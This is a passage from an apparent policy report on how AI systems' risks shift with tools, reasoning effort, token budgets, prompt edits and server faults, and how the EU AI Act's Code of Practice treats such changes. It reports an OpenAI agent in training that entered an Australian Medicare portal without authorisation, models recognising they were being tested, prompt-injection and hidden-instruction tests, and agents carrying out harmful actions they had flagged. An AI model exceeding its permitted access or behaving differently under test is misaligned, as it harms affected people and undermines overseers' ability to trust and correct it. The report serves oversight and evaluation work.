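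In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI calls the agent's access unauthorised and apologises for it. The parts of the apology that Gibson reproduces don't mention an assessment of the agent's internet access before June, and neither does the testimony that journalists reported from an Australian parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI may have done one, but if so, it did not lead to controls that stopped the agent or alerted anyone in time. The company documented the breach only by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs.

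OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Later in the month of the inquiry, the company disconnected its most advanced models from the live internet during training, and they now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

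The Medicare agent was an unreleased model in training and evaluation, so its case differs from that of a finished product that gains a tool. But an agent that has practised only on a stored copy of the web gains wider access when its developer releases it with a live connection. While it is confined to the copy, it cannot break into anyone's server, and its developer cannot observe how it behaves when a real server refuses its requests. A careful developer would test it on the live web before release, with a narrow list of permitted sites and someone watching.

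### Tools that the developer never sees

Many of a model's tools come from people other than its developer. A business can write its own tools and offer them to a model through the API. It can also use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives the example of a connector for GitHub that lets an agent read proposed changes to a program and submit its own.

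When such an agent runs through the API, the model's developer receives the tool descriptions and the model's calls, but not the code that carries out those calls. The developer also may not know what the connected account permits. A tool described as "update record" could change a shopping list or a patient's prescription. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer usually sees none of this.

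Outsiders also build new harnesses quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of the month, a programmer had published Auto-GPT, free software that ran the model in a loop and let it search the web, save files and set its own next steps. The programmer did not need OpenAI's permission. Auto-GPT often got stuck and was less capable than its early publicity suggested, but it gave GPT-4 a form of autonomy that ChatGPT did not offer.

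A developer cannot retest a model each time someone else connects a tool, but it can test the model in advance with a generous set of tools, including a terminal, a browser, file storage and a good harness, so that most later additions fall within the tested range. The developer's own harness may not be good enough for this. On CORE-Bench, a capable team using its own harness got barely half the score that Claude Code did. The developer also needs to update the set as outside harnesses improve.

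Few developers report tests of this kind. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about how they bring out a model's abilities in safety tests:

| Developer | Tools or harnesses reported in safety tests |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Tools and agent harnesses in biological and chemical tests; a code editor and a terminal in cyber tests |
| OpenAI | Tools in cyber tests; harnesses "where relevant", without naming the tests |
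| Google DeepMind | Tools in cyber tests; harnesses in tests of cyberattack, AI research and deception |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The comparison covers models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers may run tests they do not report. For the five developers in the last row, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous-capability result applies to a model with a terminal. All five had released open-weight models, and anyone can attach a terminal to those.

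### Tools in OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its most serious risk levels partly in terms of tools. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. A model can reach the top tier for cyberattacks in two ways. In the first, a "tool-augmented model" finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks on them without human help. In the second, the model, given only a general goal, plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. The second description doesn't mention tools, but a model could hardly carry out an attack without them.

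The top tier for biological and other weapons also has two routes into it. A model qualifies if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the whole process of engineering or making a dangerous biological agent on its own. A model "can be connected" if suitable equipment exists, even if OpenAI has never connected it to any. On this reading, a model could move into the tier when another company begins to sell a laboratory robot with an API.

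Consistent with this wording, OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because better harnesses and techniques may appear later. The same caveat applies to Anthropic's use of Mythos 5's results as an upper limit for Fable 5. The protein-design result shows how much a model can accomplish with specialist software, which keeps improving after a system card comes out.

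The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model evading human oversight. The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal, had reduced safeguards and was connected to the live internet. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered it, even though few of OpenAI's products combined that much access with such weak safeguards.

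## Reasoning effort and other run-time settings

A system can do more with the same weights, prompt and tools if its operator lets the model reason longer, work longer or make more attempts.

### How the same weights can do more

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each one. When it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more calculation and can build on its earlier results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of this reasoning with a method called budget forcing. When a model's reasoning reached a set number of tokens, their program inserted "Final Answer:", which made the model answer at once. If the model was about to stop too early, the program inserted "Wait," and the model continued reasoning.

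The effort settings in commercial products are less exact. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort levels in eight models on four benchmarks. At higher effort, the models often solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money, because the agents took more steps. Since users cannot see how much reasoning they get, the study recommends that companies specify what each level controls.

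Changing the effort level also changes what an agent does. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents at higher effort could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already had, and a larger share on fetching information, checking it and recovering from errors. An agent that fetches more reads more text from untrusted sources, so higher effort can expose it to more prompt injection.

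An agent can also work for longer by repeating the harness's loop more times before it has to stop. Its record may then grow too long for the model to read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the harness replace earlier steps with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This let single runs continue for millions of tokens.

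The operator or a user can also run the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that a model solves in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Thirty-five attempts are enough for an even chance. A tester who ran the task only five times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

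The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose a model scores 2% on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves the same two and never solves the rest. A hundred attempts at each task would still leave its score at 2%. A tester has to record results for each task to distinguish this model from one that has a 2% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a user who can't check the answers, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, whereas the user would have to choose one. In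 hacking, an attacker can usually check an attempt by seeing whether the attack program gets into the target.

### Hacking ability and token budgets

Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, to keep costs down. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much in cyber tests, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

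Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a test that stopped at 2 million would show a success rate of only 5%, well below the threshold.

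An ordinary criminal could afford such budgets. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, the 100 attempts in the earlier example would cost $1,000 and yield two successes on average, or $500 per success. Irregular proposes using cost per success to judge which attacks are worth an attacker's money. This cost is high when the token budget for each attempt is too small to finish the task, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens are mostly used after a fatal mistake.

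AISI also tests models on longer attacks. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Failed attempts against a real company could alert it, so an attacker might not get ten attempts.

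A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, adds that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. It also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take that person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking these may be the most damaging.

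AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. With the larger budget, the horizon also grew about 60% faster across the past year's leading models, which makes its doubling time more than a third shorter. An operator who raised a token limit this much would change the system more than many new releases do.

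Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
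| Terminal-Bench (programming agents) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (answers about health) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet raising it more than 600-fold produced almost no gain. On AISI's separate set of short hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code or an exploit. If so, larger budgets should help less with dangerous work whose results only laboratory tests can confirm.

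*AgentXploit* (2026), a study from outside AISI, found a smaller effect when it tested how well agents exploit known flaws in the software around other AI agents. Quadrupling the default token limit raised the single-attempt success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 38.4% to 45.8%, and a further increase raised it only to 46.3%. The study's own harness, also called AgentXploit, reached 59.3% under the same limit, so the harness mattered more here than the extra tokens.

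New weights can matter even more than a larger budget. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a better-protected network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A larger budget greatly improves a model's chances only if the model can already succeed occasionally.

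Newer models also gain more from each increase in budget. A limit high enough to show what last year's model could do may be too low for its successor, so testers cannot rely on one fixed budget. AISI now measures models at several budgets and looks for the point where a larger one no longer lets the model complete new tasks. A developer who has tested up to that point can later raise a product's limit without leaving the tested range. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, a later increase takes the system beyond what anyone has measured. Falling prices can have the same effect with no change by the developer, because users can then afford longer runs and more attempts.

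### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that o1-preview and o1-mini often became harder to fool when they reasoned for longer while under attack. This held across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against these particular attacks. They also found important exceptions.

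Wu and colleagues tested the idea on 12 smaller open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored hidden instructions in about 35% of cases with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. The researchers attribute the first gain mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply that rule, so an operator whose prompt lacks such a rule might gain less.

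Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. But longer reasoning can help when a model has to infer what the user wants. When *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* spread a harmful aim across several pieces of text, GPT-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model, responded safely in 27% of cases at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. An operator who cut effort from high to low to save money would raise this model's share of unsafe responses on such requests from about 20% to 73%.

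The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning, as they can with open models and some commercial ones. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests but scored the reasoning itself. In the hidden-instruction test, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. Each extra token, like each repeated attempt, is another chance for something harmful to appear. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, 100 tokens would reveal it about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time.

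How much this matters depends on the attack. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, but a hidden instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model doesn't act on it. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that calls tools while it reasons can act before it reaches a final answer, so hiding the reasoning from users does not remove the danger.

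More reasoning can also do harm because it takes time. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight current models steer an agent through a simulated city, where pedestrians and cars kept moving while the models reasoned. Raising effort above the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. Collisions while the agent was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the decisions may have improved. But collisions while it waited for the model rose from 34.3 to 56.1. One of the models, Fable, took 5.8 seconds per response at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at a higher setting, and gained only 19 centimetres of progress per decision.

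A test that paused the city while the models were thinking would have missed all of these collisions. At the default setting, the eight models averaged 3.3 collisions per trip in a paused city and 40.7 in a moving one. A developer who compares effort levels in a paused simulation could therefore choose the more dangerous level.

Agents do not always stop when they recognise a danger. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents tasks in which a harmful combination of facts was spread over several screens, such as an MRI booking for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked directly, agents with thinking turned on judged that they should stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and in only 9–15% of matching harmless ones. Yet while doing the tasks, they often confirmed the harmful action. One DeepSeek model had written down the conflict first in most of the runs where it did this. A test that only asked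 the agents about the danger would have made turning on thinking look like a nearly complete fix.

High effort can also narrow an agent's attention. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall teamwork scores of five of the six models but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's. In some tasks, the shared workspace contained a problem that no one was assigned to fix. On the tasks of this kind that Kimi could solve alone, it passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace and missed the problem. Across the six models, agents also gave in to others more often at high effort. A model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs of runs, and only at the default in 37.

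In these results, longer reasoning tends to help when a model has a clear rule to apply or facts to combine, and to hurt when delay is dangerous or outsiders can read the reasoning. They don't support a general rule that either raising or lowering effort is safe, so an operator who changes the setting has to test the behaviours that matter for the product, with the timing and tools the product will have in use.

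### Effort levels in published safety tests

Since the choice of effort can change a safety result so much, readers need to know which level the testers used. Published accounts are inconsistent about this:

| Tests | Effort level given |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | None, but separate scores for Instant and Thinking |
| Anthropic's main capability tests of Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Maximum |
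| McFadyen and colleagues' five benchmarks outside cybersecurity (June 2026) | High for OpenAI models, extra high for Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's general description of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | None |
| OpenAI's descriptions of its jailbreak and challenging-prompt tests of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None |
| Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-6 Astra notices that it is being tested | High |

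The entry for Mythos 5 comes from a summary of the system card on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, which adds that Anthropic averaged the results over five trials. For the next two products, Anthropic specifies whether the version it tested had the extra safeguards and what stage of training the model had reached, but gives no general effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the jailbreak tests ran without the safeguards used in production. Forkast reported Apollo's finding that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. That figure may not hold at the lower effort levels that many users choose.

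Capability tests look for an upper limit, so maximum effort is usually a good choice for them, but it does not always give the best result. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic first attributed the model's best score on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, to maximum effort, then corrected this to high effort.

If a model's refusals improve with reasoning effort, as GPT-oss-120b's did, a test at the highest level would overstate the protection for anyone using a lower one. This matters more now that ChatGPT uses the same GPT-6 Sol for paying users at every thinking level below Pro. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's separate scores for its fast and slow models helped readers compare the options in the menu. A single score for GPT-6 Sol would not, unless OpenAI named the level tested or showed that the level made no difference.

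### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model weights had not changed. Customers who used the API directly were unaffected.

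In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.6 from high to medium on 4 March, and explained this in a message inside the program. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, and it helped users stay within their usage limits. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it restored high effort as the default, and it later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

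The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. It also keeps recently used text in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. Cached text expires after a period of inactivity, and the program must then process the whole conversation again. On 26 March Anthropic therefore began deleting old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, but it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn of the session.

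Claude went on working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. It repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

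The third change added a length limit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction went live with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

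These problems reduced Claude's quality, but Anthropic did not report that any of them made it less safe. They show how hard it is to detect a configuration change that makes a system slightly worse. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems. The lower effort and the bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, but the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so two users of the same product could have quite different experiences.

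Each change also got through testing for a different reason. Anthropic measured the effect of lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. Tests that began with a fresh session could not trigger the caching bug, however many tasks they included. The tests of the length instruction covered the wrong tasks, and detecting a drop as small as 3% requires a large sample.

A comparable loss of safety would be even harder to notice. Programmers quickly see when an assistant writes worse code, and they complained until Anthropic investigated. Few would notice if it became slightly more willing to follow a hidden instruction. The caching bug could plausibly have made an agent less safe. For example, an agent might have worked out early in a session that it must not touch a customer database. If the bug then deleted that reasoning, the agent might still have had the task and the tools but no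 record of why it had avoided the database.

Anthropic responded by tightening its controls on prompt changes. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continues to test the effect of individual lines, and has built tools that make changes easier to review. Instructions meant for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence gets a wider set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual release. More staff will also use the public version, a practice that might have exposed the caching bug sooner.

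Anthropic did not promise to include safety tests in this process, though adding some would be a small step because the company now has to test every prompt change. In a statement to Fortune (2026), it rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users and pointed to its published account. That account is unusually detailed, but it does not identify the test that showed the 3% drop, so outsiders cannot check whether their own products would have suffered.

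### Faults in the servers

Behaviour can also change when nobody meant to change a setting. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), one fault sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another, a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips, corrupted answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at times between 25 August and 2 September.

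The last fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It disrupted sampling, the step that selects each token, so the server could pick a worse token even though the weights had computed the right probabilities. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A later update to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), adds Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults.

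Anthropic reported odd characters, broken code and weaker answers, but no harmful answers. The token selection fault still matters for safety, because a model that gives a high probability to the first word of a refusal can fail to refuse if the server drops that word. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2025, and checking would have required safety tests on the affected servers during those weeks.

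The faults were hard to find for much the same reason as the changes to Claude Code. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a test on one kind of chip would not have revealed a fault confined to another. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

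Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's statement that it never reduced model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Six months after that statement, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to make the product faster and to make users' allowances last longer. The model was as good as before, so the company could still say, as it did in April 2026, that it never intentionally degraded its models. The promise covered the weights and the API, but not the effort level that Claude Code requested for its users.

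## What current rules count as a change

Laws and company safety policies, like Anthropic's promise about model quality, may cover some changes and not others. They generally require a developer to assess a new model, but differ on whether the developer must reassess an existing one after changing its prompt, tools or filters.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. These duties are broad, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed way to fulfil them.

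Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

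### Light and full assessments in the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the Code describes two levels of assessment. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. Between full assessments, it runs "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at certain trigger points. These don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to broader testing or a new full assessment.

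The developer chooses the trigger points and has to justify them in a safety framework that it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The last two can change without changing the weights. For example, a developer could rerun its cyber tests whenever it doubles the number of tokens an agent may use or connects a tool that can run commands. These are only suggestions, so a developer could instead test every three months regardless of what it had changed, if it could justify that schedule.

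Measure 7.6 covers the second level. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It has to update the report and carry out a new full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute
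- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially
- a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate
- something happens that the developer had named in advance as a condition that would defeat its justification

The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, could have counted as a finding that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

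If a deliberate change to a model makes an update necessary, the developer has to finish the assessment and the new report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem to do this. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the developer might have to wait a month to release a deliberate change. The wait can be much shorter, because the developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

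### What makes a change material

The Code's glossary does not define "material", but in Measure 7.6 the word describes a change's effect on the developer's justification. The size of a change therefore matters less than whether the justification depended on what changed.

Suppose two developers each argue that their model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. One tested its model with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the other stopped at 2 million. Both then raise the token limit per attempt in their products from 1 million to 10 million. The change is material for the second developer, which did not test its model at the new limit, but probably not for the first. A third developer accepts that its model can carry out such attacks and relies on a filter to prevent misuse. Raising the token limit matters less for this developer than any loosening of the filter.

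The Code pushes developers towards the first position. In a full assessment, they must bring out the model's abilities with methods at least as good as those likely attackers would use, and match the tools and surrounding software they expect the model to have in use, including any planned integrations.

The AI Act contains a similar idea in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Because this definition applies to systems, it plainly covers changes to prompts, tools and filters. The Code's safety chapter is less clear about whether such changes count.

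### Is a new system prompt a change to a model?

According to a recital in the safety chapter, the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model is one component, which becomes a system when someone adds others, such as a user interface. A developer could therefore argue that a system prompt is one of these additions, so rewriting it changes the system but not the model.

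Samwald and colleagues made this argument harder to make by defining "model" broadly. According to the glossary, one model can have many versions, including ones with different tools or safeguards, and "model" refers to whichever versions are relevant. By this definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, and a developer that replaces a filter creates another version. The glossary's examples don't include versions with different prompts, but they aren't a complete list. Elsewhere, the Code tells developers to give evaluators the model's specifications, "including the system prompt". The recital that excludes systems also asks developers to consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and the inference compute, as far as they can foresee them. Another recital calls for reading the whole chapter in light of its purpose, to control systemic risk.

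There is some evidence on the other side. The drafters evidently had system prompts in mind, since they put the term in the glossary. Yet their examples of versions and of material changes both mention tools but leave out prompts.

The dispute over whether a prompt is part of the model affects when a developer must assess a prompt change more than whether it must. If a new prompt makes a model materially more willing to help with a cyberattack, the model's propensities in use have changed and the old justification no longer holds, so the developer has to reassess either way. But the rule that the assessment must come before release applies to a deliberate change "to a model". If the prompt is outside the model, the developer could release the new prompt first and finish the assessment within a reasonable time.

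The broader reading is most convincing for a prompt that serves as a safeguard. Removing an instruction to refuse requests about weapons creates a version of the model with different safeguards, much as removing a filter does. The reading is least convincing for a prompt that sets the tone or supplies the date, but editing such a prompt would rarely undermine a justification anyway. On either reading, an emergency repair that only reduces risk doesn't trigger an update, because it strengthens the justification.

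Many harmful prompt changes would also fall outside the chapter because it covers only systemic risks. Every developer has to consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for others, and the Code mentions hateful content as one possibility. xAI's retired instructions of July 2025 would have been covered only if xAI had identified such content as a systemic risk. The May edit, which made Grok push a political conspiracy theory in public replies, comes closer to harmful manipulation. The duties did not yet apply when either incident occurred.

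A router fits the chapter less well than a prompt does, because it selects among models and isn't part of any of them. Changing the routing rules changes how people use each model, which is a ground for reassessment if the effect is material. But it's hard to call this a deliberate change to a model, so the developer probably wouldn't have to complete the assessment before making the change.

### Models that are similarly safe

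The Code offers a shortcut for a model that is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. Appendix 2.2 calls this a "similarly safe or safer" model and sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the developer must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

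When the Code compares models, each "model" means a single version, so a developer could apparently compare a reconfigured version with the one it replaced. This suits a change such as lower reasoning effort, which would usually leave the benchmark scores the same or lower, but not the addition of a terminal. A multiple-choice benchmark might give the same score with and without a terminal, but the developer would know about the new affordance and so could not easily meet the first and third conditions.

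A benchmark also needs many questions to show that two versions perform equally well. If both versions would score 60% on average on a test of 500 questions, and their errors are independent, chance can easily produce a gap of six percentage points. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 18,000 questions. Under the Code, developers are to allow for such uncertainty with a sufficiently wide safety margin.

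The developer of a similarly safe model is exempt from some of the Code's requirements, such as using outside evaluators and publishing a summary of the Model Report. The older model used for comparison can be one that the developer released before the Code came out in July 2025, if the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the older model later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

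The shortcut also applies to a separate six-month rule. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is similarly safe or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A third exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". This exception omits the word "materially", so adding a single tool would seem to disqualify a model. But the six-month deadline may seldom arrive while a model is still the developer's best, because developers now replace their best models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

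### When a business changes someone else's model

A bank that builds a help desk on another company's model can also change the help desk's prompt and tools. Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider, so the bank has them only if it becomes a provider itself. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a business that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the bank would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ for further training to become a provider.

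Adding a prompt, tool or filter doesn't train the model further, so it can never meet this test. The bank could give the model a terminal, unlimited tokens and access to its payment system without becoming the model's provider, while the developer might have to complete a full assessment before adding the same terminal to its own product.

The contrast arises partly because the guidelines set out who is responsible for a model, while the Code sets out what the responsible company must do. When the bank changes its system, the original developer remains responsible for the model. If many businesses begin to connect that model to terminals, its use has changed, perhaps materially, but the developer may not find out because it often can't see what other companies' tools do. The guidelines also treat a developer's own later training as part of the same model's life, so a developer cannot escape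 its continuing duties by arguing that each update is a new product or a minor edit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025), but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access a model to test it, and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

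Access is especially useful for checking configuration changes, because the Commission could test the system the public gets and compare the results with the Model Report. It can also ask for the records signatories have to keep, which include their evaluations, safeguards, key decisions about risk and a description of how, as far as they know, their model fits into AI systems. If a developer added a browser to its chatbot without a new assessment, the AI Office could ask why it considered the change immaterial. But the Office would first have to notice the change, because the Code doesn't require developers to report every change they consider immaterial.

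### California and New York

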